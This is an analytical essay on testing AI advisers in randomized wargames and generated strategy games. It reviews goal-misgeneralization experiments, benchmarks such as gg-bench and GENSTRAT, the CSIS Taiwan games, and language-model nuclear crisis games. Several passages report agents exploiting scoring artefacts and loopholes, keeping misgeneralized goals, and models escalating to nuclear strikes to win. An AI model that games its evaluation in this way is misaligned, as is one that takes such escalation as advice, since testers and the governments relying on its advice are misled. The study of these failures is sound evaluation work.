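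Many wargame tricks are different, because they do better than sound play wherever they work. Suppose a trick gains 20 victory points in 98% of variants and loses 20 in the other 2%. It still gains 19.2 points on average, so an adviser has good reason to keep it. The tester would have to make the trick fail in at least half the variants to remove that average gain. A few unusual variants may correct an adviser who has confused two goals, but they won't stop one from exploiting an artefact that raises the average score.

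A small amount of variation is not always enough to correct confused goals. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and then enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but kept favouring the corner until the area was quite large.

In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape. A wargame can leave the same ambiguity. If the town worth the most victory points is always also the enemy's supply base, an adviser may learn to attack valuable towns or to attack supplies, and we couldn't tell which from its score.

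A third game rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they could never use. An adviser who has only played wargames with scarce ammunition might similarly hoard it when there is plenty.

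### Wargames have no robot to test on

People cannot play large numbers of episodes. Four thousand runs of an exercise as long as Global 21, which lasted nine days, would take 99 years. Programs that play each other can play far more, and Goodman and colleagues report that each agent in DeepMind's StarCraft II system experienced up to 200 years of play. Black's agents in Atlatl had only 10 million steps on random boards, compared with 256 million in CoinRun. The games are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap supports the suspicion that Black's agents had too little training.

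The CoinRun figures are for agents that began with no knowledge of the game. A human officer or a language model already knows a good deal about war and may need far fewer variants to learn a sound strategy, but that knowledge could also help either one spot a loophole after a single run. A wargame tester therefore can't assume that CoinRun's figure of 4,000 levels applies, and has to measure the gap between each adviser's performance on practised and unseen variants.

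Robot training and wargames also randomize different kinds of parameters. A robot's friction and mass are physical quantities that researchers can measure at least roughly, and friction doesn't change in response to what the robot learns. A combat table or an enemy's threshold for surrender summarizes a disputed claim about how people behave, and a human enemy can adapt to the adviser's strategy.

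Football simulators are a closer comparison. In *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Azad, Kim and colleagues write each scenario as a short program that draws the players' starting positions at random and can randomize their behavior. A player might hold his position until he gets the ball, or dribble away when an opponent comes within a set distance. A tester can read the programs to see how the training and test scenarios differ. Azad and colleagues point out that this is difficult when a generator turns random numbers directly into levels. Someone reading such a program for CoinRun would have noticed that the coin was always in the same place.

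The most important difference is that robot policies can be tested on a real robot, whereas a ministry with two strategic plans that do equally well in a wargame has nothing comparable to try them on. OpenAI's researchers had two policies with nearly equal scores in simulation, and ten trials of each on the real hand showed that one was far better. Using the hand also revealed the screw holes, and the automatic ranges started from measurements taken on it.

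Designers can check some parts of a wargame against reality. An army can measure how long a battalion takes to cross a river and correct the movement rules accordingly, but it can't measure in advance whether an enemy government will give in after losing a port. Past wars offer some evidence, but each happened only once, and a language model's training data may include the outcome.

The ministry could also try the plans in a second wargame by different designers. OpenAI's camera experiments in 2018 give some idea of how much such a test might miss. The network's average error in judging the block's orientation was 2.7 degrees on images from the program that drew its training images, 3.2 degrees on images from another graphics program, and 5.0 degrees on real photographs. The increase with the second program was less than a quarter of the increase with photographs, although some of the error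 on the photographs came from the difficulty of measuring the block's true orientation. The ministry would have good reason to distrust a plan that fails in the second wargame, but a plan that succeeds in both may still depend on something both designers got wrong.

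## Card games generated afresh to test the strategic reasoning of language models

Changing a combat threshold or a map leaves most of a wargame the same. A tester can instead generate a new game for each test, so that the adviser has to work out a strategy from rules it has never seen. Researchers now compare language models this way, but the idea goes back to the game-playing programs of the early 1990s.

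### From Metagame to games written by a language model

Barney Pell (1992), in *METAGAME*, argued that a chess program's victories were evidence that its programmer, rather than the program, had analysed the game well. Strong chess programs of the time contained a great deal of their programmers' knowledge of chess. He proposed a tournament in which programmers stop work on their programs before the programs receive the rules of several new games. Each program might have 24 hours to study the rules and then 20 minutes to play each game.

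Pell wanted a program to generate the games, and he wanted everybody to have a copy. People who invent games by hand are unpredictable, and he thought researchers needed to know what kind of game to expect. With the program, they can know the distribution of variants in advance, but not which variant will be drawn. Pell's generator, described in *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games*, randomly chooses the board size, the complexity of the pieces and how they move, within a class of games that includes chess, shogi and checkers. He also gave both players the same rules, to make the games more likely to be fair.

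A programmer can still prepare for the whole class of games. Pell's own program, METAGAMER, came with general knowledge about such games, and *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (Pell, 1993) reports that this knowledge was useful in games he had not known before the competition. This was an advance on a program built only for chess, but a human had still done some of the analysis by studying what the games had in common.

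Researchers later pursued the same goal under the name "general game playing". The web page *Metagame and General Game Playing* lists Pell's papers alongside Michael Genesereth's online course on the subject.

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces gg-bench, a benchmark of 1,000 two-player games written by OpenAI's language model o1. Each game has a rulebook and a program to run it. The researchers trained an opponent for each game by reinforcement learning, then counted how often various language models beat it. Ordinary models of early 2025 won fewer than 10% of their games, while models trained to reason at length won 31 to 36%. o1 won most often, on games it had written itself, but its lead was within the margin of error.

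Those models are now out of date, but the filtering of the games is still instructive. Only 126 of the 1,000 games passed checks that they ran without crashing, came to an end, and could be reliably won by at least one trained agent against the chosen opponent. Combat games made up 31.1% of the original set but only 9.4% of those that passed, while number games rose from 20.3% to 36.7%. These figures imply that about 4% of the combat games passed, compared with 23% of the number games. Verma and colleagues suspect that winning and losing are harder to define in a combat game. The checks weren't meant to exclude combat, but a ministry that used this procedure to test military advice would lose most of its combat games.

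The number of games can also overstate their variety. When GPT-4o wrote another 1,000 games by the same method, ten survived, and eight of those were almost identical to tic-tac-toe.

### How GENSTRAT builds a card game

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, use an ordinary program to assemble each game from parts they have checked. The games are zero-sum betting games for two players with hidden cards. The program randomly chooses the ranks, suits, hand sizes and sequence of phases, which can include betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and looking at hidden cards. Conditions link the phases, so players might swap cards only if one of them holds a king.

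Every part has its own rule text, and the program joins these texts into a rulebook. The program can reproduce a game exactly from the stored settings and a single number, the seed. One setting controls how often the program draws complicated features. When it is set low, the games resemble Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting.

Seed 4643 produces a fairly complicated game. The deck has eight cards: the 10, jack, queen and king of clubs and of hearts. Alice and Bob each start with 10 chips, put 3 into the pot and receive three cards. Some hands then let a player look secretly at one of the opponent's cards. Alice gets a look if her cards are all of one suit, which happens in one deal out of seven. Bob gets one if he has at least two clubs, or three hearts, which happens in four deals out of seven.

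In the first betting round, players can bet as much as they have. If one bets four chips or more and the other calls, betting ends. After a smaller bet, or none, each player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Both then draw a card, and a second round follows with bets of one chip. The draw empties the deck and leaves each player with four of the eight cards. A player who counts the cards can then infer the opponent's whole hand, and so has no reason to risk a chip on the peek.

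After the betting, if either player has a pair, both simultaneously choose Press, Hold or Bluff. Once the deck is empty, Bob can take a chip from Alice by choosing Press, whatever she does. If Alice has a king, the players may also swap cards. The higher total then wins the pot. A king counts as 13 points minus a penalty of 3, so it is worth no more than a 10, and a player who relies on poker habits will overrate it.

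These are artefacts of one game. A language model can find them by reading the rulebook closely, but the next game may have a different deck and no Press.

### From 12,351 draws to fifty games

Randomly combined parts often make a poor game, so Shadarevian and colleagues had the computer play each candidate 2,000 times with random moves. They rejected a game if the players averaged more than ten moves each or if one seat won more than 65% of the deals that had a winner. They also rejected it if more than 40% of its conditions were nearly always or nearly never true, or if more than 20% of its phases occurred in fewer than 5% of deals. They separately rejected games with a branch that play could never reach. About 16% of the seeds passed (2,000 of 12,351).

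Some generated games still contain rules that have no effect. In the game from seed 4643, one round of observation takes place only if the pot holds more than three chips, but the opening payments already put six in it.

Filters like these change the variant distribution. If the generator draws a game *g* with probability *P*(*g*), its probability among the accepted games is

*P*(*g*) / *P*(accepted)

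if it passes, and zero if it fails. Whatever the filters require becomes a shared regularity, even if the generator's settings don't mention it. In GENSTRAT, most of the phases in a rulebook have a real chance of occurring, because a game full of idle ones fails the check. A model that prepares for everything in the rulebook is therefore using its time sensibly. A war plan may list dozens of contingencies that never arise, while one that nobody took seriously decides the outcome.

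Shadarevian and colleagues chose fifty of the 2,000 games by first scoring every game on six rough measures of complexity. They then repeatedly added the game whose scores were farthest from those of the most similar game already chosen. This produces a varied set but favours unusual games, so an average over the fifty is not representative of everything the generator makes.

They measured the final fifty again on five properties. The most useful for telling models apart was temporal contingency, which is meant to capture how far the best move depends on what happens later. At each decision, the computer tries every action in many contexts, where a context fixes the unseen cards and the way both players will continue. It then splits the variation in the results:

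*V*(total) = *V*(action) + *V*(context) + *V*(interaction).

The action term is large if some moves are better on average, and the context term is large if luck helps or hurts all moves alike. The interaction term measures how much the comparison between moves changes with the context. Temporal contingency is the average of *V*(interaction)/*V*(total). Shadarevian and colleagues acknowledge that a game of guessing a hidden coin toss gets the highest possible score, although it involves no planning.

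Of the fifty generated rulebooks, 34 left out or misstated some detail, such as when a player pays a hidden cost. Rerunning the games with corrected text moved no model by more than one place in the rankings. The researchers also had a language model rebuild each game from its rulebook alone, then compared its version with the original. This method caught 66 of the 68 errors they planted that affected play. Wargame designers could use it to check randomized combat rules, because a mismatch between the rulebook and the simulator would penalize the advisers who read most carefully.

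### The tournament

Nine language models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. Each received the rulebook in its instructions and a list of legal actions at every turn, so the models were told how the rules varied. Every match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches. They played each deal twice, swapping seats, so both models got Bob's extra looks in seed 4643. The tournament had 20,206 such pairs, or 40,412 matches.

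The researchers estimated one strength *α* for each model from the equation

margin = *α*(first model) − *α*(second model) + noise,

where the margin is the difference between the two players' gains in chips and the strengths sum to zero. GPT-6 Astra came first with +0.72 chips per game. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed at +0.63 or +0.64, too close for anyone to be sure of the order. Llama 3.3 70B was last with −2.56, far behind the next lowest at −0.55. The distance between first and last was 1.8 chips in the third of the games with the least temporal contingency and 5.0 in the third with the most, though larger stakes may explain part of that.

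Shadarevian and colleagues could compute an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, for 27 of the games. Five leading models broke even against equilibrium play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. The simpler games no longer distinguish the best models from one another, and most of the others are too large to solve.

Playing the equilibrium strategy did not always win chips. In seed 4968, a game with three cards, a rule reveals who holds the queen. The equilibrium strategy for the other player is to bet with the king and often bluff with the jack. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama, but Llama called every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Astra's strength in that game was −0.95. GPT-5.4 folded the queen when its opponents bet, which happened to be right because they almost never bluffed. The generator had changed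 the cards and the rules, but the opponents all came from the same twelve models, so which plays won chips depended partly on those models' habits.

### Whether the ranking carries over

A tester with a small budget will want to know how many games are enough. Shadarevian and colleagues recalculated the ranking from random subsets of the games and compared it with the full ranking by rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and about 0 for an unrelated one. The median correlation was 0.89 with 5 games and 0.94 with 12. In the worst 5% of draws, the correlation with 12 games was 0.78 or less. These figures somewhat overstate how well small subsets work, because each subset was part of the full set and several of the weaker models were far apart in strength.

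The scoring rule affected the ranking about as much as an unlucky draw did. Counting wins instead of chips produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.77 with the original, because some models won often but by small amounts. Wargames scored by victory points have the same problem, and drawing more scenarios doesn't solve it.

The stronger tests used games outside the fifty. The researchers fixed their predictions of how each model would do on ten new games from the same generator before anyone played them. They also tried ten generated card games without betting, and then six games of other kinds that they built with the same software. Each test used ten models.

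| New games | Rank correlation with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten card games without betting | 0.83 |
| Card game with secret objectives | 0.88 |
| Card game about drafting from a market | 0.66 |
| Card game of timing and bluffing | 0.84 |
| Hexagon board game with hidden enemies | 0.79 |
| Repeated competition between two firms | 0.78 |
| Negotiation over a contract | 0.82 |
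| The last six games combined | 0.95 |

General chatbot ability is unlikely to fully explain why the card-game ranking matches strength on the six games. Shadarevian and colleagues compared their results with LMArena, a public ranking of general chatbot ability, which had a correlation of 0.72 with strength on the six games. After they held the LMArena score constant, the card-game ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with strength on the six games, though with ten models the uncertainty is large (0.34 to 1.00).

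The table shows only that the models ranked in much the same order on the new games as on the original fifty. Strengths sum to zero on every set of games, so the correlations could have been the same even if all ten models had played the new games worse. The comparison also doesn't measure the gap in performance between games used for tuning and held-out games, because nobody had tuned a model on the original fifty.

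The models' ranking also varied from game to game. Claude Fable 5.1, which tied for fifth in the original ranking, came first in the hexagon game but between sixth and eighth in the three new card games. Each of the six games had at most 36 pairs of matches, so some of this variation may be due to chance. But the hexagon game is the closest to a wargame, and someone who used the card-game ranking to choose an adviser for it would not have chosen the model that played it best.

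In the negotiation, both sides could gain from a good contract. Models with a higher original ranking tended to claim more for themselves (a correlation of 0.82), but the ranking was less closely correlated with the total value that a model and its partner created together (0.54). A test made only of zero-sum games may therefore be better at finding advisers who can win a larger share than advisers who can reach a good agreement, though governments in a crisis need both abilities.

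### Memorized solutions and general knowledge

A model can't have memorized the solution to a game that did not exist when its training ended. It may still know from poker that a player can bluff with a weak hand, or from game theory how to reason backwards from the last round. Shadarevian and colleagues clearly distinguish this general strategic knowledge from a memorized solution, and they don't want to rule it out because it is what they are trying to measure.

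The researchers did test one narrower possibility, that models won by treating every game as poker. If so, the ranking should be clearest in the games most like Kuhn poker or Leduc poker, two small varieties of the game. After the researchers allowed for the five measured properties, similarity to poker made no detectable difference. Skill at poker alone also can't easily explain the result for card games without betting.

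General strategic knowledge is too broad a category for a test of military advice. It includes knowledge that is also useful in war, such as the value of concealing one's strength, and knowledge that is useful only in games, such as the expectation that the rulebook covers everything that can happen. Both kinds help a model in a game it has never seen, and if every game in the test rewards both, adding more games won't help distinguish them.

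*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) is closer to a wargame. Two language models mine resources and build units on a small grid, and the map changes in every match. A player who launches a nuclear weapon wins at once, unless the other player launches in the same turn. Ricci notes that models cannot memorize the maps, but concedes that they could still transfer general heuristics. Racing to launch a nuclear weapon was evidently a good heuristic, because 85% of the 54 matches ended in a nuclear victory. In those matches, only one player launched, which Ricci attributes largely to the rule that launches are secret and simultaneous, not to a failure of deterrence.

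Fifty-four matches is a small sample, but the majority is very large. An adviser that had learned to get the bomb first would do well on any number of unseen maps. Testing that advice would require changing the launch rule, for example by letting the victim retaliate before the game ends.

### What the accepted games share and a war lacks

The fifty GENSTRAT games differ in their cards, phases and conditions, but they share the following features, some by design and some because of the filters.

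| Every accepted game | Where this comes from | A war |
|---|---|---|
| Has two players | Definition of the games | Often involves allies and neutral states |
| Is zero-sum | Definition of the games | Can leave both sides worse off |
| Averages at most ten moves per player in random play | Filter | Can last for years |
| Gives neither seat more than 65% of decided deals in random play | Filter | Often starts between unequal sides |
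| Offers a complete list of legal actions | Instructions to the model | Leaves the adviser to think of the options |
| Comes with a rulebook | Instructions to the model | Has no agreed rules for what works |

Some of these features are easy to remove. The models already exchange seats, so a game that favours one seat is fair to both of them. The main drawback of a very lopsided game is that it provides little information, because whoever has the better seat wins. A wargame tester could therefore keep many of the unequal conflicts that GENSTRAT's filter would reject and have each adviser play both sides. Without such conflicts, an adviser might never have to show that it can recognize a hopeless position and recommend a settlement.

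The list of legal actions is harder to give up, because it lets a computer run 40,000 matches without an umpire. But it also means that the adviser never has to come up with options, and an adviser that chooses well from a list may be poor at this. In a crisis, somebody has to think of a blockade before anyone can compare it with an air strike. If the tester lets the adviser propose anything, an umpire or another model has to decide what happens, and the adviser can again learn to exploit the habits of whichever one decides.

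Another experiment measured how much it helps to know the opponent's strategy, which the rulebook doesn't describe. Language models wrote fixed strategies for twenty of the games, and three models played the same deals with and without a description of the strategy they faced. They won 0.72 more chips per game with the description. In five games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible replies to the strategy. GPT-5.4 did about as well as the best reply when it knew the strategy, but got only 81% of the way from the worst result to the best when it didn't.

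The models had almost no chance to work out the strategy for themselves, since each match lasted one deal and they kept no memory of it. Shadarevian and colleagues leave play over several deals to future work. An adviser in a war may face the same enemy for months, and how well it learns from that enemy's behaviour could matter more than how well it plays a single game against an unfamiliar opponent.

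## Invasion and crisis games replayed under changed assumptions

Programs can play forty thousand card games unattended, but one game about a war over Taiwan takes a group of experts a whole day. Organizers of such war games can't sample thousands of variants, so they change a few assumptions that they think matter and play again. Researchers have recently used language models as players, which makes many more runs practical.

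### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. They ran it 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. The same rules determined the outcome of the fighting in every run, and only the scenario changed. Some rules came from past operations, such as the landings in Normandy and on Okinawa, which helped to estimate how many troops China could ship across the strait. Others came from weapons data, such as how many missiles it takes to cover an airport.

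Three runs used a base scenario, in which every key assumption had the value Cancian and colleagues thought most likely. The other 21 runs, called excursions, changed some assumptions to other plausible values. The assumptions covered political decisions, the forces on each side and their rules of engagement, and details such as competence, weapons and infrastructure. Some excursions were more pessimistic than the base scenario and some more optimistic, and in one scenario Taiwan fought alone.

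Some results hardly depended on the assumptions. In the first hours, Chinese missiles and aircraft always destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force, and some Chinese troops always got ashore. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships. Ninety percent of the aircraft losses happened on the ground.

The winner did change. The invasion failed in most scenarios, but the outcomes ranged from a quick Chinese defeat through a long stalemate to a Chinese victory, according to Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023). Cancian and colleagues concluded that a successful defence needs four things:

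- Taiwan's ground forces have to contain the beachhead.
- American forces have to join the fighting quickly, because China can cut the island off from supplies for weeks or months.
- The United States has to be able to fly combat missions from its bases in Japan.
- It also has to be able to hit the Chinese fleet quickly, and with many missiles at once, from outside the range of China's defences.

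The finding that a war would cause extremely heavy losses is therefore more robust than the finding that China would be defeated. The advice to fortify air bases in Japan and Guam depends mainly on the finding about losses, because that advice is based on where the aircraft were destroyed.

Cancian and colleagues assumed in all 24 runs that Taiwan would not surrender before American forces arrived, and called this their one major assumption. An error in any rule that no excursion altered would also have affected every run. All the runs were invasions, although China might choose a blockade instead. CSIS later had to study blockades in a separate series of 26 games, published in 2025 as *Lights Out?*.

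### Testing an assumption and testing an adviser

Cancian and colleagues wanted to know which assumptions decide the outcome, so they did a sensitivity analysis. Like a test for overfitting, this involves replaying a game under changed conditions, but the players can adapt their plans to each scenario. In a test for overfitting, the adviser settles on a plan, or at least on a method of planning, before the tester draws the variant.

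A sensitivity analyst studying the invented battle for the town would raise the combat threshold from 2.5 to 3.5 and report that Blue now needs fourteen points of force instead of ten. Someone testing an adviser would take the twelve points it recommended and find that they reach the threshold in only half the draws. An adviser could do well in every run of a sensitivity analysis by finding a new trick each time.

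Cancian and colleagues also based their recommendations on all 24 runs of the CSIS series, so they had no runs left for testing those recommendations. They could have drawn new scenarios, played them with fortified bases and the extra missiles, and seen whether American losses fell. That wasn't their purpose, and it would have taken many more days of play.

The share of runs that China lost depends on the mix of scenarios the analysts chose, so it isn't the probability that China would lose a war, either. Suppose Blue wins 90% of the runs in which it can use bases in Japan and 20% of those in which it can't. If 20 of 24 runs allow the bases, Blue can expect to win 78% of all runs. If only 12 do, it can expect to win 55%.

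Human players add noise. If an invasion fails 80% of the time regardless of a certain assumption, one run with the assumption and one without it will still have different outcomes 32% of the time, and somebody may well attribute the difference to the assumption. But analysts can see more than who won. If American fighters have no base within range and take no part in the battle, one run is enough to show why the bases matter. Single runs are much weaker evidence about factors such as surprise or resolve, which affect the outcome through the players' decisions.

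### From one scenario to a thousand

In the 1990s, Paul Davis and his colleagues at RAND developed an approach they called exploratory analysis. American defence planners were then testing their forces against one or two detailed scenarios, and a force could look adequate because it happened to suit those scenarios. Davis and his colleagues simultaneously varied the warning time, the size of the enemy, the help from allies, the effectiveness of weapons and even the model's own formulas, to find the conditions under which a force succeeds or fails. This requires a model simple enough to run very many times. Planners can then examine the most interesting cases in more detail.

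Varying assumptions together matters because one can hide the effect of another. Suppose, contrary to what CSIS found, that Blue can stop an invasion with either fighters based in Japan or bombers carrying long-range missiles, and loses only if it has neither. A tester who starts with both and removes only one in each run sees Blue win every time, and wrongly concludes that neither is important.

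The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of assumptions varied. Ten assumptions with two possible values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The base case and the ten variants that change a single assumption cover 11 of them. Playing all 1,024 at one game a day would take almost three years.

A tester who can't play them all can draw some at random. If a plan fails in a share *p* of the variants, the chance that *n* independent draws include none of those variants is

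(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of variants in which the plan fails | Chance that 24 draws miss all of them | Draws needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 14 |
| 10% | 8% | 29 |
| 5% | 29% | 59 |
| 1% | 79% | 299 |

A plan that gets through 24 runs without a failure could therefore still fail in up to about 12% of variants, at the 95% confidence level. The figures also assume that the plan always fails in a bad variant. If it fails there only half the time, the 5% row applies to a plan with 10% bad variants, and 24 runs would show no failure 29% of the time.

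The formula doesn't apply to the CSIS series, because Cancian and colleagues chose their excursions deliberately. A good analyst tests the cases where a plan seems likely to fail and may find the weakness in two or three runs. Random draws are better for finding failures that nobody thought to look for.

A designed sample, in which the tester chooses combinations that cover the possibilities evenly, gets more from the same number of runs than a random one. For ten two-valued assumptions, 24 runs are enough to include every combination of values for any four assumptions. One way to construct them uses a 12 by 12 table of plus and minus signs in which any two columns agree in exactly half the rows. The tester assigns each assumption its own column, leaving two unused, and uses the signs in each row to set the values for one run. The other 12 runs repeat these with every sign reversed.

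Suppose a plan fails whenever Japan is neutral, warning is short, the weather is good and American missiles are scarce. This is one of 16 possible combinations, so 24 random draws would miss it 21% of the time, while the designed sample always includes it. If an assumption has a continuous range, such as a warning time between 1 and 24 days, the tester can divide the range into 24 equal slices and use each slice once.

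The designed sample also measures the effect of each assumption more precisely. Each value appears in 12 of the 24 runs, so every run contributes to all ten comparisons. If Blue wins about half its runs, the estimated effect of one assumption has a standard error of roughly 20 percentage points. If the 24 runs were instead split among the base case and ten single changes, each would get about two runs, and the standard error would rise to about 50 points. Even with a standard error of 20 points, 24 human games can identify only very large effects.

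The 24 runs can still miss a failure that requires a particular combination of five or more assumptions. The list of runs is also fixed, so an adviser who has seen it can prepare for those 24 cases. To prevent this without changing the coverage, the tester can randomly decide which assumption goes with which column and which value counts as plus, and keep the result secret.

### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

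Language models can play a crisis game as often as the budget allows. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three of them lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, without seeing the other's choice. Both sides also announced an intention, which didn't have to match their action. The side with the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

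The models played 21 games, six between each pair and one by each model against itself. Payne calls nine of the games open-ended, and the other 12 had a deadline. The table leaves out the self-play games.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

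These dramatic percentages come from a small number of games. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least as uneven as Claude's would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the same is true of GPT-5.2's. The two results aren't independent, because Claude and GPT-5.2 played six of the games against each other. Claude won all three open-ended games, and GPT-5.2 won all three with a deadline.

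GPT-5.2's choices changed as well as its results. It used nuclear weapons 17% of the time in open-ended games and 100% of the time in games with a deadline. In one contest over mining rights, the side with more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", and launched a limited nuclear strike that won the game.

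This is another case of the last turn effect, here involving nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2's decision was sensible within the game, but a real government that used nuclear weapons to win a mining concession would still have to deal with the other side the next day. The result shows that the model's advice in a game with a final turn may be very bad advice in a crisis without one. It doesn't show that the model had become reckless in general.

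### What else changed with the deadline

Payne acknowledges that the tournament can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenarios, because no scenario appeared in both groups.

| | Open-ended games | Deadline games |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the crisis | An alliance's confidence, a shift in the balance of power | Mining rights, fear of a first strike, survival of the regime, a military standoff |
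| Length | At most 40 turns | At most 12, 15 or 20 turns |
| GPT-5.2's opponents | Claude three times, Gemini once | Claude three times, Gemini five times |

The open-ended games also had a known limit of 40 turns, but it was much farther away.

The change in the mix of opponents can't explain the reversal. GPT-5.2 played Gemini more often in the deadline games, but its record against Claude alone went from no wins in three games without a deadline to three wins in three games with one.

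The stakes are a more serious alternative explanation. The instructions for the first-strike scenario included a warning that the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and those for the regime scenario included advice to consider all options. Either might lead a model to use nuclear weapons, with or without a deadline. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons, and won, in both of its games over mining rights, where nobody's survival was at stake. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the deadline was not enforced. Payne gives no counts for those rounds, but they are the closest thing to a comparison in which only the deadline changed.

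A better test would play every scenario both with and without a deadline. If three pairs of models played all seven scenarios under both conditions, then swapped sides and played them again, they would play 84 games. That is four times as many as Payne ran, but still a modest number for programs to play.

Several rules also stayed the same in all 21 games, including one that gave territory to the more aggressive side, so conceding usually meant losing territory immediately. The models never chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. But the territory rule also gave them a good reason not to concede, and only a variant with a different rule could distinguish between these explanations.

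In one deadline game, Claude led by 3.98 points with two turns left, including the current one. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright, so the balance must have moved by almost nine points in at most two turns. A threat can change a crisis that quickly, but the size of the swing comes from Payne's formula. Payne hid the numerical values of the actions to stop the models from optimizing against them, but the formula didn't vary, so a model that played often enough could still learn what worked.

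The rules even produced some of the most extreme outcomes. An accident could replace a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 twice chose a less severe action and ended up in all-out nuclear war this way. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

Payne expected newer versions to supersede the three models soon, and they have. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the tournament with their successors, so the win rates come from three older models in one game and shouldn't guide anyone's choice of an adviser today.

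A simpler experiment isolates the effect of a known end much better. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a game with two actions, attack or do nothing, that ended as soon as either side attacked. The best outcome for a player was attacking a passive opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Games lasted at most ten periods, but players in the baseline version didn't know this. Another version changed only the instructions, to say that there would be exactly ten periods.

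War broke out in 65% of the 80 baseline games and in all 80 games with a known end. By a standard argument in game theory, attacking in period ten, the last, is better whatever the opponent does. If both sides will attack in period ten, neither has a reason to hold back in period nine, and so on back to the first period. The models often wrote this argument out before attacking, and 60 of the 80 games with a known end went to war in period one. A known end also encouraged aggression in Payne's games, but half of those with a deadline lasted until the final turns.

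Chupilkin's baseline also hides the end of the game, much like the uncertain ending suggested for the battle over the town. Hiding the end made war less common, but almost two thirds of the games still ended in war. Rates varied widely between models. Going by Chupilkin's reported rates, GPT-5 went to war in 95% of baseline games, Gemini in 90%, GPT-5 Mini in 75% and Claude Sonnet in none. With a known end, all four went to war in every game. Someone who had tested only Sonnet in the baseline would have concluded after 20 runs that it was completely peaceful.

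### A crisis in which one side gets an objective

League and Dawson described a different kind of crisis game in War on the Rocks in September 2026. Their AI players led two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players chose their own goals and could propose any move, whereas Payne's models chose from a list. In the first version, the players avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, without the demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

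Panda and Reddie had blamed the escalation in such games on the texts that language models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to calm or end a war after limited nuclear use. League and Dawson propose instead that the game's objectives cause the escalation. Their first two versions of the game are good evidence that the training texts don't make models escalate in every crisis. But the two explanations are compatible, because an instruction to win a dispute may lead a model to draw on the literature about threats.

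League and Dawson say they played too few runs of each version to identify the cause. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the missing objectives and the free choice of moves, and they don't know which mattered. Free moves also require an umpire, whose habits can affect the result.

If Red kept its new weapons in the third of League and Dawson's versions, as the account suggests, then nobody has played the game with the objective but without the weapons, and it might take both to start a nuclear war. Playing all four combinations of objective and weapons would settle this, and a fifth and sixth version could replace the free moves with a list. If each combination had 30 runs and the players used nuclear weapons in about half of them, a comparison between two combinations would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. That is small enough to detect the change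 League and Dawson seem to have seen, from almost no nuclear use to almost universal use.

More runs of one model would not correct its bias. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher's scale with a thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight however often the butcher uses it. They want researchers to vary the model, its version, its maker and its instructions, and to check the results against something outside the model. They also criticize games with human players. Most of the supposedly analytic wargames they reviewed had too few control runs and no adequate measure of statistical significance.

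### Changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't

If one sentence about an objective can start a nuclear war in a game, a tester may worry about the rest of the instructions too. Chupilkin argues that testers can't demand the same result under every possible wording, because there is no defined set of possible prompts to sample from and a small change of wording may turn the game into a different one. Chupilkin therefore asks for stability across meaningful variation, such as different models and repeated games.

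The effects in Chupilkin's own experiment largely meet this standard. A known end increased the war rate for all four models, and so did a third player. Letting the players exchange messages reduced it for three models and left Sonnet at zero. Removing any one model from the data didn't change the order of the four versions. But Chupilkin didn't test any rewordings of the basic instructions, so the experiment can't show how much the wording mattered.

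Chupilkin is right that a tester can't sample wordings from an undefined set. Someone has to decide which variants the set contains, and the same is true of combat tables and maps. For wording, the tester could write ten versions of the instructions in advance and have several experts confirm that they describe the same crisis. Varying the wording matters more for testing an adviser than it did for Chupilkin, who was studying theories of conflict, because the briefing in a real crisis will come from an official who has never seen the tester's prompt.

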